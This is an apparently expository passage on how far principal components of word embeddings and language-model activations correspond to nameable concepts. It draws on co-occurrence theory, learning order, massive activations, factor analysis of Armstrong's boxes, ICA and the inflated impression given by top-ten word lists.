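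Strictly, this describes embeddings before centring. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) first centres the matrix M*, then scales its leading eigenvectors in the same way and uses them as approximate PCA scores.

An invented example with four words, *David*, *Scott*, *council* and *republic*, shows why a topic ends up in a leading component. Let M* be 1.2 for each word with itself, 0.8 for two words on the same topic and −0.6 for two words on different topics. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.2, puts the two names at 0.89 and the two government words at −0.89. A second eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.8, gives all four words the same position, so centring removes it. The differences between *David* and *Scott* and between *council* and *republic* each have an eigenvalue of only 0.4.

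All sixteen entries in the table contribute to the contrast between topics, but only four contribute to the difference between *David* and *Scott*. In a real vocabulary, a topic can shift the co-occurrences of hundreds of words in the same way. This is probably the main reason leading components tend to be easier to name than later ones.

The theorem also assumes that each word has the same vector as a word and as a context, and that the top d eigenvalues are not negative. The second assumption is easily met in practice. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, M* had 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues, far more than the 200 needed for a 200-dimensional embedding.

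Karkada and colleagues checked whether the simplified model still behaves like word2vec by training both on two billion words of Wikipedia and testing them on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". Word2vec answered 68.0% correctly and the simplified model 65.1%. Factorising M* directly, without training, gave 66.3%, while factorising the PMI table gave 8.4%. The principal directions of the two trained models also matched closely. This is good evidence that M* is the right table for word2vec, but they did not compare their model with GloVe.

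### One direction at a time

The same equations predict when each direction appears during training. The spread of the words along direction k starts at a tiny value, s²ₖ(0), and rises along an S-shaped curve to λₖ. This takes a time of about

τₖ = (1/λₖ) × ln( λₖ / s²ₖ(0) )

The learning time is the logarithm of the factor by which the spread has to grow, divided by the eigenvalue. The logarithm changes slowly, so directions with large eigenvalues are learned first. If every direction in the four-word example starts at 0.01, the contrast between topics takes 1.8 units of time to learn and the differences within a topic take 9.2.

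An embedding that stops training early or has few dimensions contains the same strong directions as a larger one but lacks the weak ones.

This part of the theory also assumes that the vectors start out very small and that training moves in infinitely small steps, each computed from the whole corpus. For random starting vectors, Karkada and colleagues give a derivation they expect can be made rigorous, but not a complete proof. Their experiments followed the predicted curves closely even with ordinary training settings. The clean separation into steps comes from weighting all pairs equally. Word2vec does this only approximately, so its directions mix slightly as they grow.

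Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, had derived the same order for a simpler task, in which a network receives an item and predicts its properties. In one of their examples, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals can move, and each item also has a property of its own, such as petals for the rose.

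Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a table of items and properties into dimensions, much as eigenvectors do for M*. Each dimension has a singular value that measures its strength. Apart from a dimension on which all four items score alike, the strongest separates animals from plants. Weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. A dimension with singular value s takes a time of

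t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

to learn, where ε is its small initial strength and τ depends on the learning rate. The network therefore separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

Learning the dimensions in order depends on having two layers of weights. A network with a single layer learns them all at nearly the same time. Word embeddings behave like a two-layer network because the model fits products of two vectors, and both vectors change during training.

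Saxe and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for looking at extreme items. In their network, an item's position on a dimension is a weighted sum of its properties, so the items at each end have the most properties associated with that end. The most typical birds lie at one end of the bird–fish dimension, the most typical fish at the other, and a rose near zero. The extremes are easy to interpret here because the dimension corresponds to a real category in the data.

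Their solution assumes a network without nonlinear steps, small initial weights, slow learning and uncorrelated inputs. It does not guarantee that the broadest distinction comes first, because the distinctions between mid-level categories can have the largest singular values if those categories differ sharply enough.

### Topics, relations and categories

For the Wikipedia embeddings, Karkada and colleagues listed the words closest in angle to each principal direction. In word2vec, the first direction had *jones*, *scott*, *gary* and *frank*, the second had *government*, *council*, *national* and *established*, and the third had *adjacent*, *located*, *built* and *bay*. They describe these directions as biography, government and geography, which are all common subjects on Wikipedia. The eleventh still had a recognizable theme, with *combat*, *enemy* and *artillery*. The hundredth had *il*,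 *northern*, *di*, *worker* and *laid*, which have no obvious theme.

Biography probably comes first because so many articles are about people. However, these labels are based on short word lists, without the ratings that Hollis and Westbury used for theirs.

More abstract relations are spread over several components. Karkada and colleagues took differences between word vectors, such as *man* minus *woman* and *king* minus *queen*, and measured how much each of the 200 principal directions contributed to them. No single direction matched the differences, but a handful of the leading ones accounted for most of each difference. For pairs of verb forms such as *went* and *going*, many of these directions concerned history or change over time.

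If the gender difference is spread equally over four components, its cosine with each is only 0.5, and the extreme words of all four may be about something else. The analogy can still work, because the calculation uses all the components together. So failing to find a gender component is no evidence that the embedding lacks information about gender.

Broad categories are a more favourable case. Nava and Wyart (2026) showed this in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, using WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, such as *owl* to *bird* and *bird* to *animal*. Words that are fewer links apart tend to co-occur more. In the curve they fitted for a set of organisms, M* falls from about 0.57 at one link to 0.17 at two and 0.01 at four.

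From this they proved that the first eigenvector depends only on how general a word is, and that the main contrasts in later eigenvectors go from coarse to fine. For the organisms, the second component separated animals from plants. The next two, which have equal variance in theory, together separated birds from fish and trees from flowers.

The proof assumes that M* depends only on the number of links, that it is positive and shrinks with distance, and that the words form a perfectly regular tree. Real co-occurrences are noisier, but Nava and Wyart found the same pattern in word2vec-style embeddings for many small trees, and in the output word vectors of the language model Gemma 2B. They ran each analysis on a few selected words from one tree. In a PCA of the whole vocabulary, topics such as biography and government would also contribute variance, so the split between animals and plants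 might not be among the leading components.

The strength of a pattern also depends on words other than those that display it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied the names of the months, which form a circle in calendar order in the leading components. When they removed every sentence in which two months occur together, the circle survived in embeddings of moderate size. They explain that many other words vary with the season, so each month's relations to those words are enough to place it on the circle.

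The theorem for the circle assumes that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, and that the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce M* exactly. The predicted shapes also matched the internal vectors of large language models, which suggests that simple co-occurrence still shapes models that learn far more than co-occurrence.

### Next-token prediction

Large language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derived a similar account for this task. Their table has a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning the whole preceding text. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They subtract the mean of each column and apply SVD to the result. In their theory,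 the resulting dimensions determine how the word and context vectors are arranged.

They illustrate this with invented sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The first dimension separates plants, such as *apple* and *tulip*, from animals, such as *dog* and *shark*. It also places the context "uses sunlight for food" on the plant side and "hunts in groups" on the animal side.

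The second dimension is harder to name. Among the animals, it separates *dog* and *cat* from *trout* and *eagle*, so it looks like a dimension for mammals. Among the plant contexts, however, it separates growing roots from reproducing with pollen. Even in this tiny dataset, one dimension encodes unrelated contrasts for animals and plants.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis then analyzed samples from a collection of simple stories and from Wikipedia, each with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts. They report that individual dimensions were not interpretable in these samples. They found interpretable groups of words when they combined the signs of several dimensions, for example by taking all words that score positive on the first, positive on the second and negative on the third.

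In the stories, the words with positive values on both of the first two dimensions were verbs. The third dimension split them into past and present tense, and the fifth separated *-ing* forms from other present-tense verbs. Other combinations of positive and negative values picked out proper names and prepositions in the stories, and months, numbers and units in the Wikipedia sample. The word vectors of GPT-2, an early large language model, also formed interpretable groups.

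This method involves many choices. Five dimensions give 32 possible sign patterns and seven give 128, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis acknowledge that only some contain coherent groups. They also chose the number of dimensions partly by how readable the groups looked. The results show that the method can find meaningful groups, but a given pattern may well mean nothing.

The first few Wikipedia directions in the word2vec study were easy to read, so these results do not show that single components are always unreadable. That study used 2 billion words, whereas the samples behind these results were so small and simple that they mostly contained grammatical patterns. A leading component may have a plain meaning, but many categories will probably need several components.

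The theory relies on strong assumptions:

- The embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, while current language models have far fewer.
- Each context has a vector that can take any value, whereas in a real model the network has to compute it from the text.
- Training continues indefinitely.
- The table of ones and zeros stands in for the exact target, which is proven only for symmetric cases and otherwise rests on experiments.

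The derivation of the order of learning also replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with a squared error and starts from vectors already aligned with the SVD. Each dimension then appears at a time inversely proportional to its singular value. A small transformer trained without these simplifications behaved similarly. It distinguished broad classes such as animals and plants by the 20th pass through the data, and finer ones such as "lives in water" between the 40th and the 200th.

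### The training objective decides what comes first

If components follow the strongest patterns in the training target, changing the target should change the components. Zhao and Thrampoulidis give the simple case of a classification task in which some classes have R times as many examples as others. The singular values are √R for differences among the common classes, √((R + 1)/2) for the contrast between common and rare classes, and 1 for differences among the rare classes. With R = 10, these are 3.16, 2.35 and 1. The network therefore learns to tell the common classes apart before it learns the broader split between common and rare.

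Giving the examples of common classes less weight made all the singular values equal, and the network learned everything at the same time. The original order had come from class frequencies and had nothing to do with what the classes were.

*Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* compares embeddings learned on real tasks. Tomáš Musil trained translation models between Czech and English, and word2vec on the Czech side of the same texts. A classifier could predict a word's part of speech from either kind of embedding, with 95.0% accuracy for word2vec and 93.4% to 97.8% for the translation models.

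The embeddings contained similar information, but the task determined which part of it had the most variance. In a model that translates from Czech, the first component separated verbs from nouns, and it did so again when Musil retrained the model from other random starting points. In a model that translates into Czech, the first component separated adjectives from nouns. In word2vec, the first two components were unrelated to part of speech, and the split between nouns and verbs appeared only in components three to five.

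The third kind of model classified film reviews as positive or negative. Its first component ran from words such as *stupidita* (stupidity) to *skvostný* (magnificent) and *geniální* (brilliant). *Titanic* was at the positive end. The number 95 was also there, because reviewers often give their rating as a percentage. The negative end included *Kameňák*, a well-known comedy with a score of 29%.

The second component appeared to represent intensity, with *průměrné* (average) and *nezajímavé* (uninteresting) at one end and *naprosto* (absolutely) and *největší* (biggest) at the other. Plotted on the two components, the words formed a triangle, since strongly positive and strongly negative words are also intense. No component had a correlation above .068 with any part of speech.

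Musil read these labels from a plot of sampled words and did not compare them with ratings. The film reviews and the translations were also different texts, so the task may not explain the whole difference. But as the theory predicts, valence came first in a model whose only task was to detect it, while it was only the fifth component in Hollis and Westbury's word2vec analysis.

### High variance and importance

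In the word2vec theory, the variance of a direction determines how much fitting it reduces the loss. The reduction for direction k is proportional to λₖ², so fitting the contrast between topics in the four-word example provides 91% of the possible reduction. A direction with high variance is therefore important for reproducing co-occurrences, but it may be much less important for other purposes.

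Raunak, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, tested this with grammar. They reduced each word in a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding to its score on a single component, averaged the scores across each sentence, and trained a classifier to predict the sentence's structure from that average. One task was to predict the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, and the other was to predict its main constituents.

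| Task | Chance | Average single component | All 300 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 12.5% | 18.4% | 37% |
| Main constituents | 5.0% | 6.7% | 68% |

Accuracy neither rose nor fell with a component's rank. On both tasks, the best single component was among the 100 with the least variance. The paper concludes that a component's syntactic information is independent of its variance. The single-component scores are a fairly insensitive test of this. Their standard deviation on each task was less than one percentage point, so any trend would be hard to detect.

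Comparisons between blocks of 100 components are more informative. Raunak and colleagues split the components of GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings (fastText also uses parts of words) into top, middle and bottom blocks. On nine ordinary sentence tasks, such as judging sentiment, the top block beat the bottom block in 25 of 27 comparisons. So variance is a reasonable rough guide to usefulness for such tasks, but the margins were often small given how much more variance the top block had.

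For tree depth, though, the bottom block did better than the top block in two of the three embeddings. In fastText, the bottom block had 9% of the variance and reached 56.8% accuracy, while the top block had 75% of the variance and reached 50.7%. In word2vec, the bottom block reached 44.6% and the top block 42.5%. Someone who read only the first few components of these embeddings would miss much of what they encode about grammar.

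## Why one component need not be one concept

PCA returns perpendicular directions with uncorrelated scores for any set of points, even a meaningless one. Leading components often have a recognizable theme, but the calculation can still combine several concepts in one component or spread one concept across several.

Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009), in *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, make the same point about climate science, which uses that name for principal components. They value PCA for compressing data but object to interpreting components one at a time, because each component reflects the constraints of the method as well as the structure of the data.

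### Blended attributes

Component scores are uncorrelated, so two correlated attributes can't both be components. Goodness and strength, for example, were correlated for political concepts in Osgood's studies.

Suppose an embedding has two perpendicular directions, one for attribute a and one for attribute b. Each attribute has a variance of 1 and their correlation is .5, so the covariance matrix has rows (1, .5) and (.5, 1). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1)/√2 gives the same vector times 1.5, and multiplying it by (1, −1)/√2 gives the same vector times .5. The components are therefore the sum and the difference of the attributes:

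PC1 = (a + b)/√2, with variance 1.5

PC2 = (a − b)/√2, with variance .5

The covariance of a with PC1 is (1 + .5)/√2 = 1.06. Dividing this by the standard deviations of a and PC1, 1 and 1.22, gives a correlation of .87, and b has the same correlation with PC1. Someone who had ratings of a but not of b would probably name the component after a.

The extreme items would seem to confirm that name. An item at (2, 2) scores 2.83 on PC1, while an item at (3, 0) scores only 2.12. The top of the list would consist mostly of items high on both attributes, all of which would fit the label a.

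How serious this is depends on the attributes' variances. If they are equal, PC1 is an even blend for any positive correlation r, and each attribute correlates with it at √((1 + r)/2), which is .74 even when r is only .1. But if a has a variance of 4 and b a variance of 1, with r still at .5, PC1 correlates at .99 with a and .60 with b, so naming it after a would be nearly right. PC2 would still differ from b, since the two correlate at .80.

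It is hard to tell which case applies to a real component. Hollis and Westbury's PC5 might be mainly valence and correlate with dominance only because the two ratings are related, or it might be a blend of valence and dominance.

One component can blend even independent quantities if their effects don't simply add up. Monahan and colleagues analysed a model of a jet stream whose strength and latitude vary independently. When the changes in latitude are relatively large, the score on the first component is roughly proportional to the jet's strength multiplied by its displacement. Naming this component "latitude" would leave out the effect of strength.

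### Components with equal variance

Suppose the twelve months lie on a unit circle, with January at 0 degrees and each later month 30 degrees further round. A month at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Both coordinates have a mean of zero and a variance of 6/12 = .5, and their covariance is zero. The covariance matrix therefore multiplies every vector by .5, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

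| Axis points towards | Highest scores | Lowest scores | Variance | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | December, January, February | June, July, August | .5 | winter against summer |
| April | March, April, May | September, October, November | .5 | spring against autumn |
| midway between February and March | February, March | August, September | .5 | none |

The labels in the first two rows assume a northern climate. Rotating the axes by 90 degrees changes the first reading into the second, and rotating them by 45 degrees gives an axis with no obvious name, yet all three describe the same circle equally well. A program still prints two definite axes, but rounding errors or small irregularities in the data determine which two.

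*Seven confluence principles*, a study of atomic charges, states the general rule that when eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors among themselves gives equally good eigenvectors. Gille, in *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, advises treating components with nearly equal variance as a coupled pair. For the months, the pair clearly represents time of year, though neither axis has a meaning of its own.

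The two components are tied because the table of co-occurrences has a symmetry. In the theorem about the months, co-occurrence depends only on the time between two months, so moving every month forward by one place leaves the table unchanged. Karkada and colleagues proved that the components of such a table come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with equal eigenvalues.

The first pair goes through one cycle a year and the second through two, so one axis of the second pair can have January and July at one end and April and October at the other. By the theorem, the spacing of the months alone produces this axis, even though "extreme weather against mild weather" would be a plausible label for it.

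Calendar years do not form a circle, so the theorem predicts no such ties for them. Instead, one concept takes up several components. In the theory, the first component separates earlier years from later ones, and the second separates the middle of the period from years near its start and end. Both components are functions of the date, but someone reading the second component's extreme examples might look for something else that the early eighteenth and early twenty-first centuries have in common. Word embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves closely.

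### Sampling error and resampling

Exact ties are rare in real data, but a limited number of words may be too few to resolve a near tie. Climate scientists use a rule of thumb that Gerald North and colleagues published in 1982. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, give it as follows, where N is the number of independent items:

typical error of an eigenvalue = λ × √(2/N)

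The error in an eigenvalue is about 7% of its value with 400 words, and about 1.3% with the 12,344 words that Hollis and Westbury used. If the error ranges of neighbouring eigenvalues overlap, the analysis may mix their components.

Suppose two eigenvalues are 5.0 and 4.8. With 400 words, each has an error of about .35, so the components could easily be in the wrong order. With 12,344 words, the errors are about .06, small enough to distinguish the two eigenvalues.

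A clear gap doesn't guarantee an accurate direction, however. Quadrelli and colleagues derived a formula for the typical angle, in radians, by which mixing with one neighbour turns a component away from its true direction:

√(ρ/N) / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the smaller eigenvalue divided by the larger. For eigenvalues of 5.0 and 4.8 and 12,344 words, the formula gives an error of .22 radians, or about 13 degrees. With 400 words, it gives more than one radian, which is outside the range where the formula holds, so the direction is practically undetermined. To get an error of 13 degrees with 400 words, the second eigenvalue would have to be at most about 80% of the first.

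An estimated direction that is off by 13 degrees still has a correlation of about .98 with the true one. But errors from several neighbours add up, and later components have neighbours on both sides, so later components are less certain than the first even when the gaps are equally wide.

The figure of 1.3% is probably too low for words, because similar words such as *run* and *running* are not fully independent observations. Quadrelli and colleagues counted 168 months of weather data as only about 150 independent observations for the lower atmosphere, because neighbouring months are alike. The factor of 2 in the rule comes from the normal distribution, and errors are larger for scores with more extreme values than that distribution would produce. The rule also leaves out differences that would arise from retraining the embedding on other text.

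Resampling is a more direct check. R Documentation's *northTest*, a page for a program that applies North's rule, mentions the bootstrap as an alternative. For an embedding, this could work as follows:

1. Draw as many words as the original list contains, with replacement, so that some words appear twice and others not at all. Forms such as *run* and *running* should be drawn together.
2. Compute the components again.
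3. Match each new component to the old one with the highest absolute cosine, since signs are arbitrary.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and record how much each component moves.

If components five and six keep swapping places or rotating into each other, but the plane they span stays the same, it makes sense to interpret the plane and leave the two axes unnamed.

Parallel analysis also uses random data, comparing the eigenvalues with those from a random dataset of the same size. Components whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones have more variance than chance would give them. *Modified “Rule N” Procedure for Principal Component (EOF) Truncation* states that Rule N, a related climate test, is valid only for the largest eigenvalue, because its tests of later eigenvalues ignore the results of earlier ones.

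None of these checks can detect a component that blends two concepts. If concepts a and b have equal variance and a correlation of .5, their sum will be the first component in nearly every large sample.

### Variance unrelated to the label

Some of the variance in an embedding comes from data preparation or from how the model works. PCA can't separate this variance from differences in meaning, so the first component may be dominated by it.

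Skipping the centring step can easily cause this. If we add 10 to the first coordinate of each of the four words from the first section (*splendid*, *awful*, *table* and *idea*) and subtract 10 from the second, their positions relative to each other stay the same. Without centring, the direction (1, −1)/√2 now has an average squared score of 201 and the direction (1, 1)/√2 has 9, so the first accounts for 96% of the total. Of that 201, 200 comes from the shift that all four words share, and concreteness still accounts for only 10% of the variance between them. But the first direction's extremes are *table* and *idea*, so its 96% share makes concreteness look like by far the strongest dimension.

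Centring can also change the axes that a valid analysis produces. Karkada and colleagues note that it changes the axes for the years but not those for the months.

The choice of items can add unwanted variance too. Karkada and colleagues left out *May* when they computed the components of the months' word embeddings, because its other meaning, as in "may I", had shifted its vector. For the US states in the language model Gemma 2 2B, they discarded the first component, which had high scores for names that the model splits into two tokens, such as *West Virginia*, *New York* and *North Dakota*. Someone who didn't know how the model splits names might have looked for a geographical or historical explanation.

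#### Word frequency

Frequency is harder to remove because it overlaps with meaning. PC1 in Hollis and Westbury's study, for example, correlates with both frequency and concreteness.

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2018) proposed removing the top principal components from word vectors. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) lists this among the steps that spread vectors more evenly across directions and can improve performance on practical tasks. This was evidence that the directions with the most variance can interfere with the use of word vectors, but those directions may still carry meaning. Deleting PC1 from the word2vec vectors to remove frequency, for example, would also remove some information about concreteness.

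*All-but-the-Top* is about word vectors that don't change with context. The first principal component of a current language model's internal activations often has a different cause.

#### Massive activations

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every trained transformer researchers had examined, a few coordinates had values hundreds or thousands of times the usual size. These "massive activations" tend to occur at one position in the text and hardly change with the input. They influence where the model attends, and removing them can make the model worse.

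A few vectors far from the rest can determine the first component. Suppose that 8 of 1,000 tokens lie 100 units out along one direction and the rest have a total variance of 1. The variance along that direction is about .008 × .992 × 100² = 79, which is nearly 99% of the total. One end of the component would consist of those eight tokens, and the order of the other 992 would mean very little.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. They then recomputed the component without certain tokens. The table shows its share of the variance in five of the models.

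| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Leaving out the first token solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but hardly changes anything in Pythia or Qwen. Filtering activations by length may work better for such models. In an early layer of the newer Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of activations that were more than five times as long as the median reduced the first component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%.

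When one component holds most of the variance, explained variance is a poor measure of how much of a model's information an analysis has captured. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a small number of learned directions, on Qwen-2.5-7B. The rebuilt activations accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the first component.

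Other measured effects were smaller. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest single coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, and between 1% and 17% in individual models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components covered 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with massive activations, while models such as Llama-3-8B needed hundreds. The apparent conflict with the 96.6% for Llama-3.1-8B may be due to the first token, since Llama's result in the table depends almost entirely on whether that token is included.

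Massive activations can also mislead someone who compares directions by cosine similarity. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted a negation direction for each of several languages from Gemma models. In some of the models, a single very large coordinate accounted for most of the length of these directions and made the languages look more similar than they otherwise would.

Changing a model's design may not remove these large activations. When *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate internal channel for their answers, the large values reappeared in that channel. The choice of optimizer seems to matter more. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that researchers trained without the usual outliers by using an optimizer other than Adam. For now, anyone who reads components of activations should check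 the vectors' lengths first.

### Armstrong's metal boxes

A good test of whether components recover concepts is to apply PCA to objects whose underlying factors are known. *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) does this with 63 rectangular metal boxes. Five quantities determine everything about them: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. A fictional analyst, Tom Swift, doesn't know this and takes 11 measurements of each box, including volume, weight and surface area.

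Swift runs PCA and keeps the components with eigenvalues above 1, so each accounts for more variance than a single standardised measurement. He then rotates them to make them easier to interpret. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* explains that a perpendicular rotation keeps the total variance the components explain but divides it differently among them, so many solutions fit equally well. Swift looks for one in which each measurement belongs mainly to one component.

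His three components explain 90.7% of the variance. He names them compactness, intensity and shortness, after some difficulty naming the first. Compactness combines thickness, width, volume, surface area, weight and total edge length, and intensity combines density with cost per pound.

Keeping four components improves the result by putting thickness, length and width on separate components, but density and cost still share one. Swift then adds nine properties of the metals, such as hardness and melting point. Five components now explain almost 90% of the variance, and he names them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Armstrong concludes that without a theory stated in advance, Swift has no way to judge which of these results is right.

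Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift’s Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, reply that the fault lies mostly in how Swift used the method. They make several objections:

- Swift used PCA, which makes no distinction between variance that the measurements share and variance specific to one of them. Factor analysis separates the two.
- The eigenvalue rule kept too few components.
- The rotation forced the components to be uncorrelated, but Armstrong had made every box at least as wide as it was thick and at least as long as it was wide. In a simulation of 10,000 such boxes, the three dimensions correlated at between .22 and .60.
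- Swift ignored every loading below .7, although some were close to that.
- Only one measurement represented cost and only two represented density.
- Volume and several other measurements are products of the basic dimensions, while the method assumes sums.

Preacher and MacCallum didn't have the original data, so they used correlations that Ledyard Tucker had generated in a similar way. They replaced PCA with factor analysis, chose the number of factors partly by parallel analysis, and let the factors correlate. The four resulting factors were thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost.

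The first three factors were much cleaner than before. With Swift's method and four components, width loaded .89 on its own component, but also .38 on thickness and .24 on length. In the new analysis, it loaded 1.02 on its own factor, close to zero on thickness and −.12 on length. Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate, and the factors for the three dimensions correlated at between .42 and .65.

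This corrects much of the failure. A large part of the improvement comes from keeping a fourth component, as Armstrong had already shown, but Armstrong's Swift had no reason to prefer four to three. Parallel analysis gives a reason that doesn't require knowing the answer. It still can't separate density from cost, because the measurements contain too little information. A fifth factor had only weak loadings and didn't help.

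The repair doesn't transfer directly to embeddings. Preacher and MacCallum could look for axes on which a few measurements had large loadings because each measurement, such as width, had a meaning. Embedding coordinates typically have none, so we would learn little from simple loadings on them. We could instead look for simplicity in the scores, for example by finding axes on which a small group of words scores very high and most others score near zero.

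### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) often finds axes of this kind. It assumes that each vector is a sum of hidden factors in varying amounts:

x = As

Here s holds the amount of each factor, and the matrix A, which is the same for every word, mixes these amounts into coordinates. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) explains that ICA assumes the factors are statistically independent and relies on their distributions not being normal.

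ICA usually starts with PCA. It then divides the scores on each component by their standard deviation. This step, called whitening, gives every direction a variance of 1, so variance no longer favours any axis. ICA then chooses the rotation that makes the distribution of scores on each axis as far from normal as possible, because a mixture of independent quantities tends to be closer to normal than the quantities themselves.

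For example, suppose two independent attributes a and b are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every direction has a variance of 1, so variance gives PCA no basis for choosing axes. But the average fourth power of the scores differs between directions. It is 1 for a or b alone and 2 for the blend (a + b)/√2, compared with 3 for a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The axes furthest from normal are therefore a and b, so ICA recovers both attributes.

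Yamagiwa and colleagues applied PCA and ICA to word embeddings with 300 dimensions. The top words on one ICA axis were *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles*, and those on another were *cars*, *car* and *ferrari*. *Ferrari* also scored high on an axis for Italian things, so two axes covered much of its meaning. The top words on ICA axes were more consistent than those on PCA axes in a word-intruder test.

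The stronger evidence comes from comparing languages. The researchers ran ICA separately on embeddings for English and other languages, then used translations to match the axes. The matched axes included ones for first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals. The researchers also measured how often the matched axes led from an English word to its correct translation in five other languages.

| Method | Embeddings trained separately | Embeddings aligned beforehand |
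|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.92% | 2.13% |
| ICA | 19.48% | 43.27% |
| Mapping fitted to translations | 84.72% | 78.91% |

This is good evidence that ICA axes are less arbitrary than PCA axes, since a reading that holds in only one language may well be a quirk of that embedding. ICA still falls far short of a mapping fitted to known translations, so many of its axes probably don't match well. Because the comparison gives all 300 whitened axes equal variance, it shows little about whether the first few principal components correspond across languages.

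Whitening also undoes the arbitrary stretching of word vectors that Carrington and colleagues described, leaving only a rotation, and the last step of ICA removes the effect of that rotation. When Yamagiwa and colleagues applied random rotations and scalings to the embeddings, ICA's accuracy barely changed, at 18.60% and 43.31%.

ICA axes need to be read differently from principal components. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* found that these axes usually capture a feature at one end only, so naming a contrast between the two ends would often be a mistake. They also have no natural order by variance and differ slightly between runs. If the user requests more axes than there are real factors, some will contain only noise.

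ICA's assumptions hold only approximately for words. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) measured the relations between the 300 ICA axes of a word2vec-type embedding. Scores on different axes were uncorrelated, as the method requires, but not independent, because the squared scores on some pairs of axes tended to rise and fall together.

Because ICA's components must be uncorrelated, ICA also can't recover both a and b in the first example, where they correlate at .5. It can't determine how to divide up the months either, because after whitening, the average fourth power of their scores is 1.5 along every axis in the plane. So by this measure, ICA offers no more basis than PCA for choosing an axis that contrasts winter with summer over one that contrasts spring with autumn.

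## What extreme words and inputs show about a dimension

The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring words usually make a component look clearer than it is. This is partly because an attribute that is only loosely related to a component can still be obvious at its ends. People also tend to find something in common among the top items of almost any direction, even a random one.

### The arithmetic of a top-ten list

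If the component scores of the 12,344 words that Hollis and Westbury analysed are normally distributed, the ten highest average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. If an attribute is linearly related to the scores with correlation r, those ten words average 3.4 × r standard deviations above the mean on the attribute. With a correlation of .5, that is 1.7 standard deviations. Fewer than one word in twenty is that high on the attribute, even though the component and the attribute share only 25% of their variance.

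The top words vary around this average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or .87. About 98% of them are therefore above average on the attribute, compared with only 67% of all the words in the upper half of the component.

| Correlation | Shared variance | Top ten's average on the attribute | Above average, top ten | Above average, upper half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 4% | 0.7 | 76% | 56% |
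| .3 | 9% | 1.0 | 86% | 60% |
| .5 | 25% | 1.7 | 98% | 67% |
| .7 | 49% | 2.4 | almost 100% | 75% |

Someone who sees that all ten of a dimension's extreme words fit an attribute can't tell whether the dimension's correlation with that attribute is .5 or .7. They can also miss a real correlation if the attribute is hard to recognize from the words themselves, as frequency was on word2vec's first component.

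Comparing the two ends exaggerates the relation further. If the true correlation is .5, the correlation among only the ten highest and ten lowest words is about .89. Psychologists have the same problem with the extreme groups approach, in which a researcher studies only people with very high or very low scores. Alfred Binet did this in 1900 with the five most intelligent and six least intelligent children in a class of 32. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, used simulations to show how much this inflates correlations. Psychologists usually keep the top and bottom thirds or quarters, which is a far less extreme selection than ten words from each end of a long list. With quarters, a correlation of .5 rises only to about .62.

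Choosing extreme cases is a legitimate way to improve a test's chance of detecting a linear relation with a fixed number of cases. Preacher and colleagues accept this, though they repeat an older warning that extremes can show that a relation exists but not how strong it is.

Even the test for existence assumes that the researcher chose the attribute beforehand, but someone reading a component chooses it after seeing the words. The average of an unrelated attribute over ten words has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or .32. If the reader considers 200 independent attributes, the best-fitting one will average about .87 standard deviations above the mean by chance. A real correlation of .25 would produce about the same average.

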